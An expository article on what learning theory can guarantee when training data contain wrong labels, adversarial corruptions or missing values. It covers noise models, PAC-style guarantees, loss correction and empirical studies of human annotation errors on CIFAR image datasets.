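# Learning from corrupt or incomplete data: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

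## What counts as corrupt or incomplete data, and what does a guarantee promise?

Machine learning systems infer rules from examples, which are often wrong or incomplete. Annotators mislabel images, sensors fail, survey respondents skip questions, and people with something to gain plant false entries. The theory of learning from such data concerns what an algorithm can still get right, and how much of that anyone can prove before the algorithm runs. It grew out of statistics and computer science. In the 1960s, statisticians such as John Tukey and Peter Huber began to study estimates that remain accurate when some of the observations are outliers. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984 and extended it to maliciously altered examples a year later.

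How much false data can distort an estimate depends on the method used. Suppose that 100 sensors measure the temperature of one room, that the true temperature is 20 degrees, and that honest readings scatter around it by about one degree. Ten sensors then report 1,000 degrees in place of their honest readings. The mean of the 100 readings rises from about 20 to about 118, and someone who controlled a single sensor could raise it as far as they liked by reporting a large enough number. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, rises only to roughly 20.1 degrees. The ten false readings are all at the top of the list, so the middle falls between the 50th and 51st of the 90 honest readings instead of the 45th and 46th. To move the median outside the range of the honest readings, someone would have to falsify 50 of the 100 sensors.

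The 100 readings form a sample. The distribution is what lies behind them: the possible readings and the probability of each, which nobody observes directly. Classical theory assumes that the records in a sample come independently from one distribution. In classification, the main setting of learning theory, each record pairs an input with a label. A factory might hold records on 1,000 machines, each with a temperature and a technician's label, "faulty" or "sound". Let the truth be that a machine is faulty exactly when it runs at 80 degrees or hotter; the learner has to find this out from the records. The rule that the algorithm outputs, here a cut-off temperature, is its hypothesis. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, defines the error, or risk, of a hypothesis h as the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

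error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where c is the true rule.

Nobody can compute this number from the records alone, since it concerns machines that are not in them. The learner can, however, count a rule's mistakes on the sample. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing, from a class of rules fixed beforehand, the rule that makes the fewest. Whether ERM works depends on how rich the class is, because a class that can fit any labels will fit all 1,000 records and may still fail on the next machine. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off temperatures have VC dimension one, because a cut-off can give a single machine either label, but no cut-off labels the cooler of two machines faulty and the hotter one sound. Straight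 lines that divide points on a plane have VC dimension three. A larger VC dimension requires more examples, and a class is learnable from clean data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*.

### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every result in this field is a variation on one sentence:

> For every distribution in a stated family, and every corruption of a stated kind at rate η, an algorithm that receives at least n examples and runs for at most T steps outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most f(η) + ε.

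Theorists call this style of statement "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Each part of it is a commitment that a reader can check.

A guarantee for "every corruption of a stated kind" covers the worst case within that kind and nothing outside it. Even changes that look benign can fall outside. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) shows that seemingly helpful changes to a dataset can break learning algorithms that are optimal on clean data. Algorithms that rely on uniform convergence, including ERM, keep their guarantees. Uniform convergence means that every rule's mistake rate on the sample is close to its true error. The user must also supply an upper bound on the rate η, since many algorithms need one as an input, as Diochnos points out.

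The family of distributions may include every distribution, which makes the result distribution-free, or only one, such as the uniform distribution. A distribution-free result is harder for an algorithm to achieve, but the user can rely on it without knowing which distribution the data come from.

The δ covers bad luck in drawing the sample and in the algorithm's random choices. If δ is 0.01, one training run in a hundred may fail completely. The error bound separately limits how often predictions are wrong. In Diochnos's definition, the algorithm trains on noisy examples but has to predict the clean labels. Some theorems instead bound the disagreement with the noisy labels, so readers should check which labels a guarantee refers to.

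The error bound separates the excess error ε, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the term f(η), which does not. For some kinds of corruption f(η) is zero, and a later section discusses how small it can be under an adversary. The guarantee also includes n and T to distinguish what is possible from what is practical. For example, searching through every rule in a class for the one with the fewest mistakes may work very well in theory but take too long to run.

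The median fits this mould. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) contains a proof for readings that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to which an adversary has added false readings up to a share η of the total. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Then, for any t at or above the point where Φ(t) = 1/2 + η,

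Pr[|median − μ| > tσ] ≤ 2 exp(−2n(Φ(t) − 1/2 − η)²).

With η at 10 percent and σ at one degree, the smallest admissible t is about 0.25, so f(η) is about a quarter of a degree, and no number of readings brings this bound below that. If ε allows another quarter of a degree of error, the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 62 percent for 100 readings, but 99.95 percent for 500. At η = 1/2 no t satisfies the condition, so there is no guarantee.

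### Models of corruption

A corruption model is a set of rules for which records may change and how. Most models involve an adversary, an imagined opponent who makes the worst changes the rules allow. The table lists the models roughly from weakest to strongest, except for Huber's mixture model, which comes from statistics and is listed separately at the end.

| Model | Which records change | How they change |
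|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | A coin with the same probability η decides for each record | The label flips |
| Massart noise | A coin decides, with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below a fixed bound under one half | The label flips |
| Agnostic noise | The adversary chooses, up to a share η | Labels only, at the adversary's choice |
| Malicious noise | A coin with probability η decides for each record | The adversary replaces the whole record |
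| Strong contamination | The adversary sees the whole clean dataset and chooses, up to a share η | The adversary replaces the whole record |
| Huber's mixture | Each record comes, with probability η, from a second distribution | The adversary picks that second distribution in advance |

Take the 1,000 machine records again, let 100 of the machines run between 80 and 84 degrees, and set η at 10 percent.

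Under random classification noise, a software fault flips about 100 labels, scattered over all temperatures. The true cut-off of 80 disagrees with about 100 records and a cut-off of 84 with about 180, so ERM still picks a cut-off close to the true one. Massart noise is more like the errors of a human technician, who mislabels 10 percent of the machines near 80 degrees, where the decision is hard, and 1 percent of the clear cases. The learner does not know the error rate for each machine.

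An agnostic adversary that can also change 10 percent of the labels instead marks all 100 machines between 80 and 84 degrees as sound. A cut-off of 84 then fits the data perfectly, and ERM outputs a rule that is wrong about one machine in ten.

A malicious adversary cannot target records like this, because coin flips determine which records it can corrupt, and these include only about ten of the hundred machines in the band. But it may rewrite those records entirely, and it replaces them all with forged records of machines that run just under 84 degrees and carry the label "sound". About 90 honest records in the band still contradict the forgeries, but the forgeries outnumber them. A cut-off of 84 makes about 90 mistakes and a cut-off of 80 makes about 100, so ERM again picks the wrong cut-off.

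Under strong contamination, the adversary reads all 1,000 records and replaces the 100 in the band with forgeries, so no honest record contradicts the false cut-off. The forgeries can also lie outside the band. If each recorded a temperature of 5,000 degrees, they would ruin an estimate of the machines' average temperature, which changing labels could not affect. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, also allow this adversary to know the learning algorithm and use unlimited computing power.

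The malicious adversary is not strictly more powerful than the agnostic one, because it can change entire records but cannot choose which, while the agnostic adversary can choose the records but change only their labels. Strong contamination includes both kinds of noise. Blanc and colleagues describe two advantages it has over malicious noise. The strong adversary can remove records as well as add them, while the malicious one in effect only adds them. The strong adversary also knows the entire sample, while the malicious one knows only the records generated so far.

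Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, put most of these models into one scheme. Each change to a record has a weight, and the average weight over the dataset may not exceed 1. If every change has weight 1/η, the adversary can alter a share η of the records, which is strong contamination. Agnostic noise gives the same weight to a changed label and infinite weight to a changed input. They prove that, for any choice of weights, an algorithm that withstands an adversary who commits in advance can also withstand one who sees the sample first, provided that it collects a larger sample and runs on a random part of it. Their bound on the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size.

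In Huber's mixture model, from 1964, the adversary chooses the corruption before the data are drawn. The learner receives samples from (1 − η)D + ηE, where D is the distribution of interest and E can be any distribution. For example, a tenth of the machine records might come from another factory's log. The adversary cannot look at the sample or remove honest records. Under strong contamination it can do both, so *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) ranks that model as stronger. Even in Huber's model, estimates cannot in general converge on the truth as the sample grows while η stays constant, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the model quite pessimistic for that reason.

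Terms vary between authors, which causes confusion. Statisticians use "strong contamination" for what learning theorists call "nasty noise", but Diochnos does not count it as noise. In his usage, noise arises while the data are being generated, and the adversary can tamper only with randomly chosen records. In a poisoning attack, the adversary chooses which records to corrupt, within a budget fixed in advance. Random, Massart and malicious noise are therefore noise, while strong contamination is poisoning. This distinction is useful because it separates cases by who picks the records, which in the factory example made the difference between 100 scattered errors and 100 errors in one place. Diochnos also uses "malicious classification noise" for noise that changes only labels, which is much milder than the malicious noise in the table.

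### Missing and unrepresentative records

Missing data can also lead to wrong conclusions. The statistician Donald Rubin classified missing values by what causes them to be missing, and his three classes remain standard. Suppose some of the 1,000 temperature readings are blank.

Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any of the data, as when a logger drops a random tenth of its readings. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the dataset records. For example, old machines may have worse sensors, but if every machine's age is recorded, an analyst can compare machines of the same age. The name "missing at random" misleads many readers, because these gaps do follow a pattern, though the recorded data can explain it. Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the unrecorded values themselves. If sensors cut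 out above 90 degrees, for example, the hottest readings are missing and the factory looks cooler than it is. The soundness of imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, depends on which of these mechanisms caused the gaps.

Whole records can also be missing. Blanc and Valiant use the term subtractive contamination for the case where an adversary deletes up to a share η of the sample before the learner sees it. Covariate shift is a related but milder problem. It occurs, for example, when the factory sends records from only its newest machines, so the mix of inputs is unrepresentative but the relation between temperature and faults is unchanged.

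Many models of corruption are in use, often under several names, and there have been attempts to classify them in a single scheme. A recent one, *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2026), represents corruption as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each clean record a set of probabilities for what the learner will see instead. It classifies corruption by whether the rule alters inputs, labels or both, and by whether the alteration depends on the input, the label or both. For example, random classification noise alters labels with a constant probability, while a technician who overlooks faults more often than he reports false ones alters labels with a probability that depends on the true label. The scheme shows that corrupt labels are equivalent to clean data with a different penalty for mistakes, while corrupt inputs also change the set of rules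 that the learner is in effect choosing from.

Iacovissi and colleagues prove that the scheme can represent every change of one probability distribution into another, but selection bias, as originally defined, fits only after reformulation. When they analyze the consequences of corruption, they assume the kernel is known and compare types of corruption qualitatively, without error rates. A kernel that treats records one at a time also cannot represent an adversary who reads the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt. Worst-case guarantees are still stated in terms of the models in the table.

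### Why the model comes first

An author has to fix the corruption model before proving anything, because some corruption destroys the information that the learner needs. The tool for saying when this happens is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time are 0.1 apart. The distance is also the smallest share of outcomes that someone must change to turn data from P into data from Q, which is the meaning that matters here. Changing one toss in ten from tails to heads makes the fair coin look exactly like the biased one.

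If an adversary can arbitrarily change a share η of the data, and two possible truths lie within distance η of each other, the adversary can make either look like the other. A million recorded tosses with 60 percent heads may come from a biased coin with accurate records or from a fair coin with altered records. More tosses would not help, since the data would look the same in both cases at any sample size. Diochnos calls this type of proof the method of induced distributions.

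The machine records show that what can be guaranteed depends heavily on the corruption model and little on the corruption rate alone. A tenth of the machines are between 80 and 84 degrees, so the two candidate cut-offs produce labelled data at distance 0.1. An agnostic adversary with η at 10 percent can therefore turn data from one cut-off into data from the other. Under random classification noise at the same rate, a moderate number of records is enough to tell the cut-offs apart, because about 90 percent of the labels in that range are "faulty" if the true cut-off is 80 and about 10 percent are if it is 84.

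An adversary can make distributions that lie further apart indistinguishable, because it can change the data from each to look like something halfway between them. If one coin lands heads 40 percent of the time and another 60 percent, changing a tenth of the tosses makes both look fair. Once the corrupt fraction η reaches one half, the adversary can make data from any two distributions look like an equal mixture of both. This is why Hopkins and colleagues find that no algorithm can estimate the mean of an arbitrary distribution when half or more of the sample is corrupt, and why guarantees for a single answer assume η < 1/2.

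These guarantees are also useful when there is no adversary. Hopkins and colleagues show that an algorithm built for strong contamination still works, up to constant factors, on honest data from a distribution that is close in total variation distance to the family the analyst assumed. This matters in practice because real measurements seldom follow a bell curve exactly. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that an adversary who may shift the distribution by η in total variation is strictly stronger than one who may only mix in outliers, as in Huber's model.

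The learner must know something about the clean data as well as the corruption. Suppose 99 percent of temperature readings are 20 degrees and 1 percent are a million. If the million-degree readings are corrupt, the true mean is 20, but if they are correct, it is about 10,020. Unless an assumption rules out one of these cases, a corruption rate of 1 percent is enough to make the mean impossible to estimate to any fixed accuracy. If all clean readings are identical, however, the majority value is exactly right for every η below one half. Theorems about averages work between these extremes, usually by assuming that the clean data has limited variance or follows a bell curve. The stronger the assumption, the smaller f(η) can be.

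## When do wrong labels average out?

Wrong labels do the least harm when they fall on the records at random, as in random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability η. Take a rule whose true error is R. It disagrees with a recorded label if the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Together these give

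disagreement(h) = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analyzed this noise model in 1988, and the equation is central to their results. The noise adds η to every rule's disagreement rate and multiplies the differences between rules by 1 − 2η. That factor is positive as long as η is below one half, so the rules keep their order, even if no rule in the class is perfect. The rule with the lowest expected disagreement is therefore also the most accurate, and ERM needs no modification. In the factory example, η and R are both 10 percent, so the expected disagreement rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 percent, which is why about 180 of the 1,000 records contradict a cut-off of 84 degrees.

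### The price in records

A learner sees disagreement rates on a sample, which scatter around the expected ones. Noise makes this scatter more of a problem, because a rule with error ε now trails a perfect rule by only (1 − 2η)ε. To avoid confusing the two, the learner has to measure every rule's rate to within half that gap. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent observations strays from its expectation. For one rule and n records, the probability of missing by half the gap or more is at most 2 exp(−nε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Adding this up over all |H| rules in a finite class, and keeping the total below δ, gives a sufficient sample size:

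n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For infinite classes, a term that depends on the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of |H|. The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidate cut-offs, an allowed error of 5 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent.

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Sufficient records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 15,300 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 27,100 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 61,000 |
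| 0.4 | 25 | 244,000 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 976,000 |

The table overestimates how many records are needed, because its formula grows with 1/ε² and Laird later proved that a sample proportional to 1/ε is enough. The second column matters most. It shows that moderate noise requires relatively few extra records, and that the number rises steeply only when the noise rate is near one half. The table doesn't include the computing time that ERM needs.

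In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) state the same relationship in reverse, that n noisy labels are as useful as n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. They use it to motivate a formula for predicting a language model's loss from the amount and quality of its training data. For this they approximate (1 − 2η)² by (1 − η)², the square of the fraction of labels that are correct, which overstates the value of the noisy labels. With 10 percent of labels wrong, the exact factor is 0.64 and the approximation gives 0.81.

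Diochnos proves that ERM needs no more records than it does under random flipping if an adversary decides whether to flip each label that the coin selects. The proof starts with every selected label flipped, then lets the adversary restore some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the true rule and at most one from any other rule, so any rule that had more disagreements than the true rule still does. The argument requires the true rule to be in the class and the coin to choose the records, so it does not cover agnostic noise.

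### Estimating the noise rate

The formula for n contains η, which the learner does not know. The learner can use an upper bound on η instead, but a loose bound makes it collect more records than it needs, and the guarantee no longer holds if η exceeds the bound. Without any bound, the learner can't tell whether it has enough data, since 30,000 records are enough in the example at 20 percent noise but far too few at 40 percent.

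Under random classification noise, the bound on η can be estimated from the data. If the class contains the true rule, that rule disagrees with the labels at an expected rate of exactly η, and no other rule has a lower expected rate. The lowest rate in a large sample is therefore close to η. The sample size needed also depends on η, so Angluin and Laird avoided the circularity by guessing the bound. Their algorithm, which Diochnos presents with a simplified proof, tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. In round r it draws a fresh sample, large enough to measure every rule's rate to within 2^−(r+2), and accepts the guess if the lowest rate is below it by more than that margin. If η is 20 percent, the lowest rate is typically about 0.2. The first guess of 0.25 then fails because the rate would have to be under 0.125, and the second guess of 0.375 passes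 because the rate only has to be under 0.3125.

The accepted bound can be closer to one half than η is, but Diochnos shows that its distance from one half is at least a quarter of η's. Using the bound in place of η therefore increases the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² at most 16-fold, however close η is to one half. If the class has no perfect rule, the procedure still yields a safe upper bound on η, but it no longer estimates η. For example, a lowest disagreement rate of 18 percent may mean 18 percent noise and a perfect rule, or 10 percent noise and a best rule that is wrong about one machine in ten.

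### Errors that differ by class

Suppose instead that the technician overlooks faults more often than he reports false ones. Let η₊ be the probability that a faulty machine is labeled "sound", and η₋ the probability that a sound machine is labeled "faulty". Plain ERM can then fail completely. For example, if the technician misses 60 percent of faults and never reports a false one (η₊ = 0.6, η₋ = 0), most faulty machines are labeled "sound" at every temperature, so the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels calls every machine sound.

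A learner that knows the two rates can undo the damage by changing how it scores mistakes. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss for predicting t when the label is y, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Natarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced it with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − η₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ηᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋),

where −y is the opposite label and ηᵧ is the flip rate for class y. The corrected loss is unbiased: averaged over the random flips, it equals the original loss on the clean label. Suppose that the technician misses 30 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 10 percent of sound machines, so the denominator is 0.6.

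| Prediction | Loss if the record reads "faulty" | Loss if it reads "sound" | Average for a faulty machine | Average for a sound machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 1.5 | −0.167 | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0 |
| "Faulty" | −0.5 | 1.167 | −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.167 = 0 | −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.167 = 1 |

On average, the corrected losses equal the losses that the learner would have computed from perfect labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that individual corrected losses can be negative. They also vary more than the original losses, so the learner needs more records. The number of records needed grows without limit as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1. If both rates equal η, the corrected loss for counting mistakes is (ℓ − η)/(1 − 2η). This only shifts and rescales the original loss ℓ, so the learner picks the same rule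 as plain ERM.

The correction needs both flip rates, and noisy data alone may not reveal them. Suppose that 70 percent of the machines at 80 degrees or hotter are labeled "faulty", and 10 percent of the cooler ones are. The technician in the table would produce these figures if all the hot machines were faulty and all the cool ones were sound. But a technician who never errs would also produce them if 70 percent of the hot machines and 10 percent of the cool ones were faulty. More records would not help us tell which is the case. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states more generally that the noise rates are not identifiable without further structural assumptions, even if the noise depends only on the class.

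Most PAC analyses rule out the second account by assuming that a fixed rule determines the true labels, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes. The weaker assumption that some kinds of machine are certainly faulty and others certainly sound also works. Under it, the highest rate of "faulty" labels among all kinds of machine is 1 − η₊ and the lowest is η₋. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes estimating the flip rates from the range of an ordinary classifier's scores, and combines these estimates with corrected losses to train neural networks.

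### Networks that can fit any labels

Everything so far relies on a class that is small compared with the sample, a condition neural networks usually break. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard image networks can perfectly fit training images with completely random labels. The equation for expected disagreement still applies to such a network, but its disagreement with the training labels is zero at any noise rate, so it cannot be used to estimate the network's true error.

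Many networks tolerate wrong labels in practice because they tend to fit the correct ones first. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved a version of this in 2020 for networks with one hidden layer. When the inputs form well-separated clusters and a small enough constant share of labels is wrong, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, at first fits only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones requires moving the network's parameters much further from their starting values, which takes many more steps, so stopping early avoids fitting the noise. Real images do not form such clean clusters, and the theorem does not give practitioners a rule for when to stop.

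*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the opportunity disappears. The study fine-tuned pretrained image networks on labels with known errors for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the share of training images on which one network's prediction disagreed with the label, which is the quantity Angluin and Laird's algorithm uses to bound η.

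| Labels for the CIFAR-10 images | Truly wrong | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs | Flagged by the gradient check after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, majority of three | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Human, one annotator | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Human, worst of three | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| Artificial, uniform flips | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 54.8% |

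After two epochs, the network can be used to estimate the share of wrong labels to within three percentage points. After 40, it has fitted nearly all of them. The last column comes from a test that Li and colleagues designed for networks that have already fitted wrong labels. For each training image, the test computes the gradient, which records how each parameter would have to change to fit the label better. Fitting a wrong label makes the gradient small but leaves its pattern largely intact. The test flags an image if its pattern, recomputed with another class's label, is a better match for that class's typical pattern. On the CIFAR and Food-101 image collections, at least 93 percent of the flagged labels were wrong on average, so the number of flagged labels is close to a lower bound on the number of wrong ones. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy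 settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

### What human annotators get wrong

For years, researchers tested methods for noisy labels mainly by flipping the labels of standard datasets at random, sometimes at different rates for each class. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead collected real mistakes by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Three workers labelled each image. The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.2, 18.1 and 17.6 percent, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.0 percent. They also built a deliberately hard set, called "worst", which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2 percent of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled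 each image, and 40.2 percent of the labels were wrong.

These errors depend on the image as well as its class. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the flip rates between groups. They also generated artificial noise with the same average rate of flips from each class to every other class. The artificial flip rates were nearly the same in all five groups, while the human ones differed, and the difference between the two kinds of noise was statistically significant (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

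They then trained the same network with several published methods on both kinds of noise. Forward correction adjusts the loss using estimated flip rates for each pair of classes. Co-teaching+ trains two networks that pick out small-loss examples for each other, on the theory that networks fit correct labels first. DivideMix uses the loss to identify labels that are probably wrong, discards them and treats their images as unlabelled.

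| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, "worst" human labels | Accuracy lost compared with artificial noise | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, human labels | Accuracy lost compared with artificial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 9.0 points | 55.5% | 1.2 points |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 7.1 points | 57.0% | −0.1 points |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 2.6 points | 57.9% | −0.6 points |
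| DivideMix | 92.6% | 0.3 points | 71.1% | 0.7 points |

Human noise was much harder than artificial noise for the simpler methods on CIFAR-10, although the class-to-class flip rates were the same. On CIFAR-100 the difference almost disappeared. Forward correction beat standard training by only about two points on the human labels and, judging from the figures, by just 0.2 points on the artificial ones, where its assumptions hold. An unbiased loss doesn't stop a network from memorizing wrong labels, and memorization was probably the larger problem. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorized human errors more readily than artificial ones, which they attribute to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

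### Noise that depends on the input

The derivation for random noise partly extends to flip rates that vary with the input. Suppose the flip rate η(x) at input x never exceeds some η_max below one half, which is called Massart noise. Compared with the true rule, a wrong rule has one more disagreement with the labels wherever it errs and the label is correct, and one fewer wherever it errs and the label is flipped. Its expected disadvantage is its error R times the average of 1 − 2η(x) over the inputs where it errs, which is at least (1 − 2η_max)R. If the class contains the true rule, ERM therefore still finds a good rule, but with the guarantee for random noise at the constant rate η_max.

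If the rate of wrong labels varies between machines, a less accurate rule can fit the labels better. Suppose that one rule errs on 10 percent of machines, all correctly labeled, and another errs on 12 percent, where 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The first rule disagrees with the labels on 10 percentage points more of the machines than a perfect rule would. The second disagrees on only 2.4 points more, because on the 12 percent it gets wrong, it disagrees with 60 percent of the labels and a perfect rule disagrees with 40 percent. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, then selects the second rule, although it is less accurate.

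Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Let p(x) be the true probability that a machine with readings x is faulty, and p̃(x) the probability that its recorded label is "faulty". They define the relative signal strength at x as

(p̃(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), or zero if this is negative.

If a fixed rule determines the truth, the signal strength is 1 − 2η(x) for flip rates up to one half. It is zero wherever the more common recorded label is wrong. Suppose the signal strength exceeds some κ on all inputs except a share s. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a problem on which its excess error is at least s/2 plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n). ERM that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most s plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the richness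 of the class. This upper bound assumes that the class contains the best rule for predicting the noisy labels. More data shrink the second term but not the first. Holding the second term constant takes 1/κ² times as many records, the same factor as 1/(1 − 2η)². *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion, with an error floor that is proportional to the noise level and that plain ERM matches.

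Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal for learners that know nothing about its structure, and the floor applies to these learners. Loss correction can get below the floor because it uses extra knowledge about the noise. For example, the technician who misses 60 percent of faults leaves zero signal on every faulty machine, so ERM fails there, but a learner that knows his two error rates can still recover the truth.

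If each input has only one possible true class, the rule that best predicts the noisy labels is always correct if and only if the true class remains the most common label at every input. With more than two classes, this can hold even when most labels are wrong. For example, with ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, it holds as long as fewer than 90 percent of the labels at each input are wrong.

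To apply this result without interference from memorization, Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels, using image features from DINOv2, a network that had learned from images without labels. The classifier reached 95.7 percent accuracy with the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10 and 83.2 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.3 and 73.8 percent for the best methods on the public leaderboard at the time. The comparison favors the linear classifier, since DINOv2 had learned from a large collection of other images. But the result fits the theory, because the noisy labels could not distort the features and a linear classifier is too simple to memorize many errors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the "worst" labels have zero signal on at most 4 percent of images, though 40 percent of the labels are wrong.

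Methods that try to identify wrong labels depend more on the form of the noise. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, low contrast or random pixel noise and had four image classifiers label them. They compared this with an older benchmark in which weak classifiers label the intact images. They then trained networks on the intact images, with about 48 percent of labels wrong in both benchmarks. Co-Teaching, the predecessor of Co-teaching+, reached 65.8 percent accuracy on the older benchmark but only 43 to 45 percent with labels from low-contrast or noisy images. Standard training fell much less, from 63.3 percent to about 60. The errors in the new benchmark are concentrated in a few classes. With pixel noise, for example, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage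 points, and only 24 percent of the images with that label showed frogs. A network can learn such a consistent error as easily as a correct label, so Co-Teaching keeps mislabelled images and discards correctly labelled ones. At noise rates of 10 to 20 percent, the two benchmarks gave similar results.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the flip rates at each input and correct for them. This is impossible without assumptions, because each input could have its own unknown rates. *MIND* (Ren, 2026) studies labels written by other models, whose errors follow recognizable features such as the edges of objects or surfaces without texture. It assumes that there are a small number of error patterns and that the flip rates at any input are a weighted mixture of them. According to its theorem, the patterns and weights are identifiable if each pattern occurs in pure form on some inputs, leaves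 the true label the most likely one, and has a flip-rate matrix of full rank. These conditions look too weak as stated. The account of the technician's labels with 30 and 10 percent errors and the account with no errors both satisfy them with a single pattern, yet the two produce identical data. In practice, the method substitutes the network's own predictions for the missing true labels, so it depends on those predictions being mostly right.

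### Errors that annotators share

A common remedy for wrong labels is to ask several people and take the majority. This works if they err independently. With three workers who have the error rates in the CIFAR-10 study, the majority label would then be wrong on at most 8.3 percent of images, and with eleven such workers, on at most about 0.6 percent. The observed rate for three was 9.0 percent, which is close to the independent rate, but the workers' errors still overlapped. Wei and colleagues report that all three workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the images and were all right on 59.79 percent, so on about 240 images all three chose the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on about three images. Confusion between similar classes, such as car and truck, accounts for some of the excess, and the official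 label may sometimes be wrong.

On images like these, more votes make the result worse. Suppose a blurry cat looks like a dog to 60 percent of people. A majority of three annotators is then wrong 65 percent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 percent, and a majority of 101 98 percent. Averaging therefore works only if the true label is the most likely one at each input, which a low error rate over the whole dataset does not ensure. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), which uses blurry X-rays as its example, makes the weaker assumption that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 at every input. The recorded label is then still informative about the true one, but for one of the two classes it can still be wrong more often than right.

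Errors of this kind are also the hardest to find. In the CIFAR-100 labels, the check by Li and colleagues caught 54 percent of the errors that confused unrelated classes but only 28 percent of those within a group of similar classes. In a separate set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, it found 39 percent of the wrong labels on images that at least nine in ten annotators classified correctly, and 11 to 18 percent on images where annotators disagreed more.

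## What is the lowest error possible when an adversary alters the examples?

Annotators sometimes share a mistake by accident, and an adversary can create the same situation deliberately by placing false records where they match or outnumber the genuine ones. Some error f(η) then remains however large the sample is. Learning theorists have known how small this error can be since 2002 for rules that give every input one fixed label, and since 2026 for rules that may randomize their predictions.

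### Two worlds with the same data

Lower bounds on this error come from the method of induced distributions, which Diochnos presents as the standard technique for negative results about malicious noise. The adversary makes two possible truths produce the same distribution of data, so the learner gives any particular answer equally often under both.

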